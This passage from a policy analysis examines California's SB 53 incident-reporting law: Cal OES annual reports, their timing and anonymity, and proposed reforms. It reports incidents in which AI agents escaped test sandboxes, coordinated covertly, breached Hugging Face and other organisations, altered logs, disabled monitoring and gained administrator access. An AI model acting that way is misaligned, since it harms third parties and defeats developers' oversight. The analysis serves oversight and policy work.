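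The first report had not appeared by early December 2026, but it was not late under either reading of the deadline. From 2 January 2027, the Legislature's list could show the report as overdue even though Cal OES could reasonably say it has twelve months left. Nobody can fine Cal OES for a late report, because SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers.

### Three invented years

Because the reporting threshold is high, Cal OES may have only a few incidents to describe, or none. Combining thousands of records can show a pattern without identifying individual companies, but a total based on one record contains the same information as the record itself.

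Suppose that one year's report contains this sentence and nothing else about incidents:

> Cal OES reviewed no critical safety incidents during this period.

This could be true for several reasons:

- No model did anything dangerous.
- Models did dangerous things, but none of the events met the legal definition.
- At least one event met the definition, but nobody reported it, because the developer overlooked it, misjudged it or kept quiet.
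- Someone reported an incident, but Cal OES had not finished its review.

An annual report with zero incidents could be good news about AI, but it could also mean that the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow or that companies are breaking the law by not reporting incidents.

For 2026, at least, readers would have other evidence. In November the Governor of California cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. In his September order, he had asked for advice on changing the definition to cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers", which suggests that it did not clearly cover them already. Readers could therefore rule out that nothing had happened in 2026, and a narrow definition would be the most likely explanation. In a year with less publicity, they would have much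 less evidence.

Readers can learn little about unreported incidents from a zero in the annual report. A company reports an incident only if its staff notice it, recognise that it qualifies and file. Suppose that three incidents meet the definition in a year and that each independently has a 40% chance of reaching Cal OES. The probability that the agency receives no reports would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If each incident had only a 20% chance, that probability would be about 51%. Because nobody knows the real chance, readers can't calculate the number of incidents from a zero.

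California has previously reported a misleading count of zero for AI systems. State agencies tell the technology department each year which "high-risk" automated decision systems they use. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reported that officials had found six such systems a year after reporting none, and that the state should have reported some of them the first time. These systems are very different from frontier models, but that count, like the count of critical safety incidents, depended on organisations recognising that a definition applied to them.

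Now suppose that the report covers one incident:

> Cal OES reviewed one critical safety incident, in which a frontier model deceived its developer to evade monitoring. The incident was associated with internal use, and no one was injured.

If a company had described an event like this on its blog in March, most readers would assume it was the same one, and the anonymity would be gone. The blog post would probably contain far more detail than the annual report, but readers would still learn from the report that Cal OES thought the event met the definition. That would help other developers decide what to report and help researchers interpret later counts. If a rival had publicly disclosed something similar, readers could also infer that Cal OES had not reviewed it or had decided it did not qualify.

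But the match could be wrong. The company with the blog might have concluded that it had no duty to report, while another company reported an incident that the public doesn't know about. Readers would blame the wrong developer and miss the incident that was reported.

Cal OES could avoid this by withholding small numbers, as health agencies often do to protect patients. The federal Medicare agency prohibits publishing patient counts from one to ten. Under a similar rule, Cal OES might publish no number other than zero for years.

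A busier year might produce this:

Cal OES reviewed five critical safety incidents from three developers. Four involved deception of the developer, and one involved an injury after a loss of control. Three of the five were associated with internal use.

Five incidents can be divided among three developers only as 3-1-1 or 2-2-1, so at least one developer had more than one incident. If readers could match two of the incidents to public statements by one developer and another to a second developer, they would know that a third had at least one incident it had not publicly disclosed. There are few frontier developers, so there would be few candidates for the third. The developers could work out more. One that had filed three of the reports would know that two competitors had filed one each.

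Readers interested in the models would learn less. They could infer that at least two of the incidents during internal use involved deception, because only one of all five incidents did not. But they could not tell whether the injury happened during internal use, which many of them would want to know first.

If the annual report gave a total of five incidents, outside researchers could not tell whether that was a large number. It depends partly on how much work the models did during the year and how closely the developers monitored them. The company that reported the most incidents may have the best monitoring. The act also does not define what counts as one incident, so a group of AI agents that broke into four companies might count once or four times. If the total rose to ten the next year, the cause could be more dangerous models, heavier use, better detection or a change in the law.

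### The two companion reports

The Attorney General must produce a similar report on what his office hears from covered employees, the safety staff whom SB 53's whistleblower rules protect. The requirement has the same "beginning January 1, 2027" wording as the one for the Cal OES report, and the report goes to the same recipients. He must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. This is sensible because a developer's managers might need only a few details to guess which member of a small safety team had contacted the state.

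These numbers may be small too. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but the Attorney General does not have to include their reports in the annual report. Some covered employees will go to a federal authority or use the anonymous internal channel that every large developer must provide, so their concerns might never reach the Attorney General.

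For an outside assessor, this report would be most useful when compared with the one from Cal OES. Employees could complain that a developer failed to report an incident. If Cal OES had reviewed no incidents but the Attorney General had reviewed three such complaints, the zero would be weaker evidence that none had occurred. But the act does not require the Attorney General to sort complaints by subject, and a total of three without subjects would be little help.

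In its annual report, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident, though that definition is a bigger reason why so few events qualify. The recommendations change the law only if the Legislature acts on them.

If the Legislature lowered the computing threshold, more companies would have to report, and Cal OES could count more incidents even if models had become no more dangerous. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies. At present, a researcher who sees a model misbehave may be unable to check how much computing power its developer used to train it, and therefore whether the developer had to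 report the event.

The California Department of Technology asked the public for advice but accepted only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The Hugging Face incident happened in July. In August, Anthropic stated that one of its misbehaving models was not a frontier model, which is the sort of evidence the department needs. The department can still consider both because SB 53 requires it to assess recent developments.

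### Whether Cal OES will be on time

Cal OES has been slow to finish another kind of report, the after-action report it must write after each disaster on how the authorities responded and what they should do differently. According to an analysis of the California State Assembly's *AB 2475* (2026), a bill to tighten the deadlines for these reports, 23 were still in progress, some dating from 2017.

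The backlog may be even larger. According to Margolis's *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports*, since 2017 Cal OES had completed only six of the more than 100 after-action reports that the law required. In 2019 the state auditor found that Cal OES had finished eight reports for 65 emergencies declared over five years. A Cal OES project manager had told the director that the agency had never completed a report on time.

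Such delays can be serious. During two fires in 2017, officials sent crucial evacuation messages only in English. A year later, Butte County also sent its alerts only in English during the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The auditor thought a prompt report on the 2017 fires might have led the county to prepare better.

Cal OES's disaster reports are an imperfect guide to its AI report. For a disaster report, *Government Code section 8607* (Public.Law) requires Cal OES to work with the state and local agencies involved, review the response and recovery, and draw conclusions. Cal OES told the auditor that local agencies were often slow to share what they knew. The AI report could be a few pages of totals from forms Cal OES already has, which someone could write in a week.

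The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that receives SB 53 filings, is a closer comparison. State law required the center to send the Legislature four reports on federal cybersecurity grants, the first by the end of 2023, according to an extract on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Cal OES's list includes the first two, along with the center's reports on cybersecurity in local schools for 2024 and 2025. The list does not give filing dates, so it is unclear whether the center met its deadlines, but it has produced reports of this kind.

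Staffing is one of two causes of the disaster backlog that could still affect the AI report. In his reply to the auditor, the agency's director at the time said that the people who wrote the reports were also responding to the disasters. The center's staff could face the same conflict during a major cyberattack.

The other cause is an ambiguous deadline. The law requires an after-action report "within 180 days after each declared disaster", and Cal OES chose the later reading, 180 days after the declaration ends. Some declarations stay open for years, often so that recovery funding can continue. In March 2026 Newsom ended 18 of them, the oldest from 2015, and 52 others remained open. SB 53's phrase "Beginning January 1, 2027" also allows an earlier and a later reading, although here the later one is the better reading. The first report could well come in the second half of 2027.

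### Fields that would make the report useful

Cal OES could produce a much more informative report without naming a company. SB 53 sets minimum contents for the report and doesn't prevent the agency from adding more, as long as it leaves out the information the law excludes.

| Field | What a reader could learn | Does Cal OES already have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, reviewed and still waiting, with separate figures for developers and the public | Whether a zero means that nobody filed | Yes |
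| Reports that did not meet the definition, and the condition each one failed | How Cal OES interprets the law | Yes, after its review |
| Number of developers that filed | Whether the incidents come from one company or several | Yes |
| Kind of incident, with internal use shown for each kind | Where each kind of danger arises | Yes |
| Typical time from incident to report | How long incidents go unnoticed or unreported | Yes, from the dates on the forms |
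| Who noticed: a monitoring system, an employee or an outsider | Whether developers' monitoring works | Only if the developer explains |
| Type of safeguard that failed, and whether the developer has tested a repair | Which protections need work | Only if the developer explains |
| Types of information that Cal OES left out, and why | How far to trust the totals | Yes |

The figures on reports received would help readers most in interpreting a zero in the annual report, and they reveal almost nothing about any company. Publishing the details of individual incidents is riskier. In a year with one incident, every extra field makes the developer easier to identify. Cal OES could publish the basic counts each year and hold back the details until it has enough incidents to combine, perhaps over three years. Researchers would have to wait for the details but would eventually get them.

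With these fields, a report for a year with no critical safety incidents might read:

Cal OES received six reports, four from developers and two from members of the public. It reviewed all six and found no critical safety incidents. In three cases, a model broke into an outside system but did not deceive its developer, and no one was injured. In two, a model deceived its developer during a test designed to elicit that behavior. In the sixth, the model was below the computing threshold.

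An attacker could not use this paragraph, but an assessor would learn from it that models had broken into other people's systems at least three times, and that the count was zero because of the definition, not because nobody had filed reports. The paragraph would still leave out incidents that nobody reported.

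## Working out when the information would arrive

An outside assessor who relies on SB 53 must wait for Cal OES to publish its annual report. An assessor who also publishes once a year can then include the new information only in the next edition. If the two publication schedules are poorly aligned, an incident that a developer reports within 15 days can take more than two years to appear in a major assessment of AI risk.

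### When the major assessments close

The International AI Safety Report has come out twice, on 29 January 2025 and 3 February 2026. The second edition appeared just before a summit of governments in India, in time to inform the discussions there, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). If a future summit were held at a different time of year, the report's publication date might well change too.

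The International AI Safety Report stops taking new evidence some weeks before publication. The first edition was finished on 5 December 2024, about eight weeks before it came out. On 20 December OpenAI announced striking test results for a model called o3, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, added a separate note about them. An important late development can therefore be included, but a few totals from a California agency would probably not get a separate note.

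The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma arises partly because evidence about AI risks emerges slowly. Incident reports could be some of the quickest evidence available, since developers have to file them within 15 days of discovery, but most of the delay comes after filing.

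Bengio's team also publishes shorter Key Updates between editions. It released two in 2025, on 15 October and 25 November. The second date comes from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). According to the foreword to the first, which a Chinese research site reposted as *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025), one publication a year is not enough because AI can change significantly within months or even weeks. The second covered risk management. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports that the number of AI companies adopting risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that it remained uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice. Incident figures would help to show how well they work, if the figures arrived in time for an update.

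The General Assembly resolution that created the United Nations panel in August 2025 asks it for one summary report a year, to present at global meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. If the panel keeps to a mid-year schedule, it could use Cal OES's January figures within about six months of their publication.

Evaluators such as METR, and most academics, can publish whenever they have something to report. They only have to wait for Cal OES.

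### Two incidents followed to publication

Suppose one developer discovers a critical safety incident on 10 January 2027 and another discovers one on 1 December 2027. When information about each incident would reach an assessment depends on several assumptions.

- The developer recognises on the day of discovery that it must report the incident, and files on the last permitted day.
- Cal OES finishes its review in time for its next annual report.
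- Cal OES publishes in the first days of January. For the first incident, it makes no difference whether Cal OES publishes its first report at the start of 2027, too early to include the incident, or spends almost the whole year on it.
- The International AI Safety Report keeps appearing every February, and its writers keep finishing in early December.
- The annual report contains enough about the incident for an assessor to use.

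The last assumption is optimistic because SB 53 requires so little, and nobody has promised that the International AI Safety Report will continue until 2029.

The first developer must file by 25 January 2027. The incident appears in the annual report of January 2028, almost a year after its discovery. The February 2028 safety report will have been finished about a month earlier, so the first full edition that can use the incident comes out in February 2029, nearly 25 months after the discovery.

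The second developer must file by 16 December 2027. If Cal OES reviews the report in about two weeks, over Christmas, the incident can appear in the same annual report as the first, only a month after its discovery. But it would also miss the February 2028 edition of the safety report and would not appear there until February 2029. Readers of the safety report would therefore learn of both incidents on the same day, although the developers discovered them almost eleven months apart. If Cal OES finished the second review after New Year, that incident would appear in the annual report of January 2029 and the safety report of February 2030.

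January is therefore an unfortunate month for Cal OES to publish. The results would be quite different in October:

| | Discovered 10 January 2027 | Discovered 1 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's deadline | 25 January 2027 | 16 December 2027 |
| Annual report, if Cal OES publishes each January | January 2028 (12 months after discovery) | January 2028 (1 month) |
| First full safety report that could use it | February 2029 (25 months) | February 2029 (14 months) |
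| Annual report, if Cal OES publishes each October | October 2027 (9 months) | October 2028 (10 months) |
| First full safety report that could use it | February 2028 (13 months) | February 2029 (14 months) |

If developers file at random times of year, the average wait for the annual report is six months, whether it is published in January or October. The further wait for a full safety report is 13 months after a January publication but only four months after an October one. Publishing in October would therefore cut the average total wait from 19 months to 10, without extra work for Cal OES. Under the better reading of SB 53, an October report would also be on time.

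Other publications could fill some of the gap. If the annual report comes out in January, the UN panel might mention both incidents in mid-2028, and a Key Update might do so that autumn. But all these periods start when the developer discovers the incident. If an event goes unnoticed for two months, as Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police did, assessors learn of it two months later.

### The first month after the Hugging Face breach

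The evidence about the Hugging Face incident came out outside SB 53's reporting process, because Cal OES decided that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

Hugging Face made the first announcement on 16 July 2026, three days after the attack ended. It disclosed a significant breach and said an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. Outsiders now knew that an AI agent could carry out an entire attack on a real company, but they didn't know whose agent it was and could reasonably have assumed that a criminal was behind it.

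OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the agents were its own and had escaped from one of its tests. This changed what the event meant, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's account did not answer outsiders' questions about the sandbox, the models' instructions and earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena listed other unanswered questions, such as how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and alert the victims, and when it would restart the tests.

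An assessor needs those answers to decide what the breach is evidence of. If the sandbox was weak, the breach mainly shows that OpenAI's security was poor, whereas escaping a strong sandbox shows more about what the models can do. A model that escapes under heavy pressure to score well is also less worrying than one that escapes with little prompting, at least as evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

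OpenAI staff gave more details in early August at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. They said the models had collaborated through message boards without human involvement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

The legislative hearing followed on 10 August. According to the CalMatters transcript, John Lindsay of OpenAI said that agents in separate sandboxes had passed information to one another through Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. He said OpenAI had stopped the tests and completely redesigned the test environment. Its investigators had billions of agent actions to review. The security company CrowdStrike was helping investigate the network side, while METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' reasoning.

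Jonathan Snow of Cal OES partly answered one of the open questions when he told legislators that OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not managed to fix it in time. He gave no dates and did not describe the earlier behaviour or explain why the breach fell short of the reporting threshold.

Another witness, Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said that when Hugging Face, the victim, tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work, so it had to use a Chinese model that it could run itself. An assessor who studies whether AI helps attackers more than defenders would want to know this. It would probably never appear in an SB 53 incident report, because the developer writes the report and the victim has the information.

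### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI promised to give government authorities a technical report and to publish its findings when its review was finished, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama's attorney general opened his own investigation without waiting for the findings. The independent report by METR and Redwood came out in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

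The two groups had access to records that no outsider could have demanded under SB 53, but OpenAI limited what they could study. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. Even if that activity began on 31 May, the investigation did not cover nearly four weeks of it.

The investigators did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. They also agreed not to examine how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated the incident and repaired the damage.

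Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely discussed OpenAI's failures as an organisation. He thought it was still unclear what the company had known and when.

Researchers can rely on the report to understand how the agents behaved during the period it covers, but not to determine whether OpenAI ignored warnings, because the most relevant weeks and decisions were outside its scope. The narrow scope had some justification, since a full security audit could have taken much longer and revealed weaknesses that OpenAI had yet to fix. But OpenAI also benefited from the omissions, and outsiders had no way to judge which reason mattered more.

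### The subpoena and the lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could demand the missing information. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, he opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. The subpoena came about ten weeks after OpenAI revealed its role.

*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes an inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI and its models, alongside broader monitoring of whether AI companies comply with California law. The announcement gave outsiders almost no new facts about the breach. A subpoena can force a company to answer, but the answers go to the Attorney General, and the public may have to wait for a lawsuit to learn them.

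In this case the lawsuit came on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face's first notice. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) summarizes Bonta's accusation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

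Besides more than 80 losses of control during testing, the California Attorney General's complaint alleges that swarms of experimental agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Administrators can usually change settings and permissions that ordinary users cannot, so agents with that access might be able to interfere with the controls on them. This allegation may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face to people assessing loss of control, because it concerns OpenAI's ability to govern its own systems.

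In the complaint, Bonta writes that the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, which is shorter than the period from 9 to 13 July given in the California Assembly's paper. The two accounts may count different stages of the campaign. He also writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, which may have left him unable to describe the 80 losses of control more fully. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the case appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

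The total would be much more useful with the number of tests. Eighty losses of control in a thousand tests would be alarming, while eighty in ten million might not be, depending on what the agents did. From the total alone, an assessor can conclude that the Hugging Face breach was not unique, but cannot calculate how often such events happen.

### How Anthropic found its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to find incidents it had overlooked. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the company went back through about 141,000 of its own test logs because OpenAI had published an account of the breach. Anthropic found the three break-ins before the end of July.

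The cause was different from the one at OpenAI. An outside company that ran the tests had left an internet connection open by mistake, and Guru said that Claude had not escaped from a sandbox. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access. Claude then used basic techniques to break into three real organisations whose names closely resembled those of the invented targets in the test. Guru said that the models appeared to believe they were still inside the exercise, and that the break-ins affected no customer data.

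Outsiders therefore learned that a hacking test can go wrong because a barrier is missing, as in Anthropic's tests, and not only because agents defeat one, as OpenAI's did. An evaluator who had read only about OpenAI might have strengthened the sandbox without checking whether a contractor had left the connection open.

The risk of a break-in depends on how many of Anthropic's tests had an open connection. Its figures give a rate of about one break-in for every 47,000 logs, but if only 300 tests had an open connection, the rate among tests where a break-in was possible would be one in 100. Anthropic would need to publish the actual number of those tests before anyone could use its figures as a base rate for other tests.

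The review led to changes within weeks. Guru said that Anthropic had halted the tests, told the affected organisations, and brought in an outside group to review what had happened. For the time being, Anthropic was running only evaluations without open internet access while its safety teams built better monitoring.

If OpenAI had reported the breach confidentially to Cal OES and told nobody else, Anthropic might never have searched its logs. Cal OES could have warned Anthropic, but SB 53 does not require such warnings. A sentence in an anonymized annual report would have come too late, and Anthropic probably could not have worked out from it which logs to check.

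### Comparing voluntary disclosure with SB 53

To compare the two routes, suppose OpenAI had concluded that it had to report the breach and had said nothing publicly. If it discovered its role by 21 July, its report would have been due by 5 August. Cal OES could then have included the incident in its first annual report, sometime in 2027.

| What outsiders learned | When they learned it | What the annual report could have told them |
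|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had breached a company | 16 July 2026 | Possibly the same, between January and December 2027 |
| The agent belonged to OpenAI | 21 July | Nothing, because the report is anonymized |
| Agents had worked together through message boards | Early August | Something, if OpenAI had mentioned it and Cal OES had included it |
| Agents had altered their logs | Late August | Probably nothing, because OpenAI would not have had to update its report |
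| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | 16 November | Only a count of any cases that met the legal definition and that Cal OES had reviewed |

Voluntary disclosure was much faster and fuller. If the next International AI Safety Report is finished in early December 2026, on the same schedule as in 2024, all the evidence in the middle column will have been public for at least two weeks, but its writers would have had nothing from Cal OES.

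However, an assessor who published quickly, at the beginning of August, would have repeated the early explanation of the agents' motive, which METR and Redwood corrected later that month. SB 53 would not necessarily have avoided this problem, since developers do not have to amend their reports.

It is also not clear that all of this was voluntary. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, had its own evidence, and might eventually have identified the attacker. OpenAI may have intended to disclose the breach anyway, but it could not count on keeping its role secret. The May incident in which its agents hijacked a German website became public only in September, when Reuters connected it to OpenAI. That delay of about four months may be a better guide to how long disclosure takes when victims do not know who attacked them.

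OpenAI chose when to publish its account, which independent groups to admit, and which questions those groups would not examine, even though an outside victim could contradict the account. A company can make these choices in good faith and still give outsiders a favourable picture of its conduct.

The silence of other companies is a larger weakness. In August, silence from laboratories other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could equally have meant safer models, worse monitoring or more cautious lawyers. SB 53 applies to all frontier developers, so a count of incidents from Cal OES could eventually correct that bias, although only for incidents that meet the definition and that developers report.

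Lawsuits may make the bias worse. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring, along with a later research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another laboratory could reasonably conclude that disclosing problems gives the state evidence. Bonta would answer that OpenAI disclosed too little, since he accuses the company of misleading the public and withholding information from his office. Both can be right, and the outcome of the case may influence the next company's decision more than the strength of either argument does now.

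### Which uses can wait a year

A year's delay does little harm to the study of trends or base rates. A researcher who wants to know whether models deceive their developers more often than they used to needs several years of figures anyway. An insurer that reviews its prices once a year could use last year's base rate, such as the number of incidents per million hours of agents' work, provided that Cal OES or the companies also published how much work the agents had done.

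The annual report covers incidents according to when Cal OES reviewed them, so readers could misjudge even trends unless it also gave the year each incident occurred. Suppose three incidents occurred in 2027 and three in 2028, but Cal OES did not finish reviewing two of the 2027 incidents until 2028. The annual totals would be one for 2027 and five for 2028. Some readers would see a fivefold increase, and with numbers this small, even careful readers might struggle to rule out a real increase.

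Evaluators can't wait that long to improve their tests. By 25 August, five weeks after revealing its role in the breach, OpenAI had announced that an upcoming model called Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It had also paused some work on Astra until stronger controls were in place. Quiroz-Gutierrez's account of that decision shows how soon the lessons from testing one model may apply to the next. An evaluator who first read about the July breach in an annual report would have run many tests on newer models by then, perhaps in sandboxes with the same weakness.

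Warnings are even more urgent. If agents have found a flaw in widely used software, other companies need to know within hours or days so that they can repair it. If an agent is using a company's stolen passwords, that company needs to know immediately. An annual report is too slow to provide these warnings, and an assessment published every February is not intended to provide them.

Cal OES could itself issue a warning, without naming the developer, as soon as it received a sufficiently detailed report. Snow told the August hearing that Cal OES's cybersecurity center was writing a playbook for sharing information across the cybersecurity and AI communities. He did not say whether it would cover incident reports under SB 53.

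## Changing the law so that more reaches assessors

Most proposals for improving SB 53 would send more information to the state. Outside assessors gain only if some of it then reaches them, so it is worth asking three questions about each proposal:

- Would developers report more events?
- Would the reports contain more?
- Would anyone outside government see the information sooner?

A proposal can do well on one of these and badly on another. A shorter filing deadline, for example, would mostly help officials. If developers had one day to report instead of 15, Cal OES could respond two weeks earlier, but outsiders would still wait about six months on average for the next annual report.

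### What Cal OES could do without a new law

Cal OES could publish its interpretation of "critical safety incident", preferably with a few worked cases, which would be more useful than general advice. Officials could say whether they expect a report when an agent rewrites its logs to fool a scorer, or when it switches off a monitor and then denies it. If they did expect reports in such cases, developers would probably report more events. Outsiders could read the guidance immediately, and it would help them understand what later incident counts include.

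Cal OES may struggle to enforce such guidance. California agencies generally cannot enforce an interpretation that applies broadly unless they have adopted it as a regulation after public notice and comment. SB 53 appears to expressly authorize Cal OES to make regulations only to designate a federal alternative to state reporting. A developer could therefore treat the guidance as advice and defend its own interpretation in court, although a cautious company would probably file the report anyway.

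Expanding the incident form would be easier, because state law is less strict about forms and their instructions. Cal OES could add optional fields for details that the present form omits, such as which safeguard failed. Some developers would fill them in, if only because leaving a direct question unanswered looks bad.

The reporting form could also include a box where the developer writes a sentence or two that Cal OES may publish at once. The developer's consent would remove much of the reason for secrecy, although officials would still have to check that the text did not help attackers. Companies that already disclose their incidents would be the most likely to use the box, so it would do little to get other companies to disclose theirs.

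Cal OES could also ask large developers for more frequent internal-use summaries, including an extra one whenever their staff begin using a much more capable model. Officials would then be less likely to miss a model like Mythos Preview between two filings, but outsiders still wouldn't see the summaries.

Publishing counts more often would help outsiders more. SB 53 requires a report every year but does not appear to stop Cal OES from releasing totals every quarter. If developers filed at random times and Cal OES counted each report on arrival, the average wait for a report to appear in a published total would fall from six months to about six weeks. But most quarterly totals would be too small to publish with any details.

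### The Carnegie recommendations

In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the network of people and organisations that can evaluate AI systems. They also expect other governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

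These aims would lead to more and fuller reports. It is less clear that outsiders would see them, because Singer and colleagues rely on government bodies to check companies' claims. A stronger evaluation network would help outside experts only if they had access to the evidence.

Several of the people behind the Carnegie report have ties to the organisations it concerns, which Carnegie mostly lists beside their names:

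- Michael Chen, one of its writers, now works at Cal OES.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another writer, is now at Anthropic.
- Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI.
- Mark Ghilarducci, also an adviser, is a former director of Cal OES.
- Conrad Stosz, a writer, works at Transluce, an evaluator that could gain work if California required more outside evaluation.

Chen, Cuéllar and Ball moved after their work on the report. People with this experience know what an agency or a laboratory can realistically do. They may also be slower than an outsider to suggest that either should give up its confidentiality.

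### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. It was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

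OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This is much easier to apply than the current definition, because nobody has to be hurt and the developer does not have to work out whether its model deceived it. The word "could" might also cover a model that was capable of a break-in but failed. However, the definition leaves out everything that happens inside the developer's own systems.

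Compulsory monitoring would fill an important gap, because a developer has to report only what it discovers. But neither The Next Web nor Quiroz-Gutierrez describes OpenAI asking for fuller incident reports or for publication. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, which would be more useful to outsiders.

OpenAI fought SB 1047 hard and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI found the company's new account of its support "a little funny", but he welcomed the request. He thought the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, so it helped for them to hear it from OpenAI.

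Other critics suspect a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" around established developers. He accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they also benefited OpenAI. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not.

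His objection is stronger against monitoring than against reporting, because monitoring thousands of agents takes engineers and computing power, while an SB 53 report takes a few sentences. Even the smallest training run that the law covers probably costs tens of millions of dollars. Start-ups that modify someone else's very large open model may have the most reason to worry, since the act's count of computing power includes the original training and they could arguably be covered. The Legislature could exempt them from continuous monitoring and still require them to report a break-in.

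OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, which ended without the change.

### Wider triggers and the power to investigate

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting requirements on what the government and the public most need to learn. They want developers to report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would require a report, but so would other events, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

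The three definitions give quite different results for the same events:

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's definition | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed; Cal OES said no | Yes | Yes |
| An agent breaches the Australian Medicare portal | No, unless it also deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes | Yes, if it could have compromised confidential information | Yes |
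| Agents weaken OpenAI's internal safety monitoring | Unclear | No, because no third party is involved | Yes |
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No, because the model did nothing | Yes |
| A model fakes a screenshot to pass a test | Probably not | No | Probably not, because researchers already know that models do this |

The word "unexpected" is also a problem, because a company that predicts its models will try to break out could say that an escape did not surprise it. It would help to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The working definition of "incident" in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes them, but it is too loose for a statute, as the paper acknowledges, since almost any serious software error could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances.

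Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency refine the list through regulations. The agency could add an event when a new danger appeared and drop one when officials understood it well enough. This flexibility is also their best answer to the fear of over-reporting. California's legislature could revise the statute too, but it took a year to pass SB 53 and has not yet changed the law's definition of an incident.

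Regulations could also require fuller reports. Since officials cannot predict every detail they will need, Arnold and Llerena want them to have investigative powers. Cal OES could then ask how hard it had been to regain control of a model, whether any harm was continuing, and when the company planned to restart its tests. But if Attorney General Rob Bonta's account of his subpoenas to OpenAI is right, investigative powers do not guarantee answers. An agency would need people who knew what to ask for, and Arnold and Llerena expect it to rely partly on outside auditors.

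They would allow slower reporting in some cases. If a full report would distract engineers from containing an incident, the developer could send a simple notice and explain later. Developers could also combine reports of less urgent events and submit them periodically. This would keep the work manageable, and the later report would probably be more accurate.

Arnold and Llerena recommend sharing information with whoever can act on it, including the federal government, close allies and companies with the same software flaw. They also name Britain's AI Security Institute as a source of expertise. The institute could use a confidential report to improve its own tests within weeks. But writers of a public assessment need evidence that they can cite and readers can check, so they would benefit mainly from Arnold and Llerena's recommendation to also let governments publish information about incidents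 where appropriate.

### The ASSURE Act

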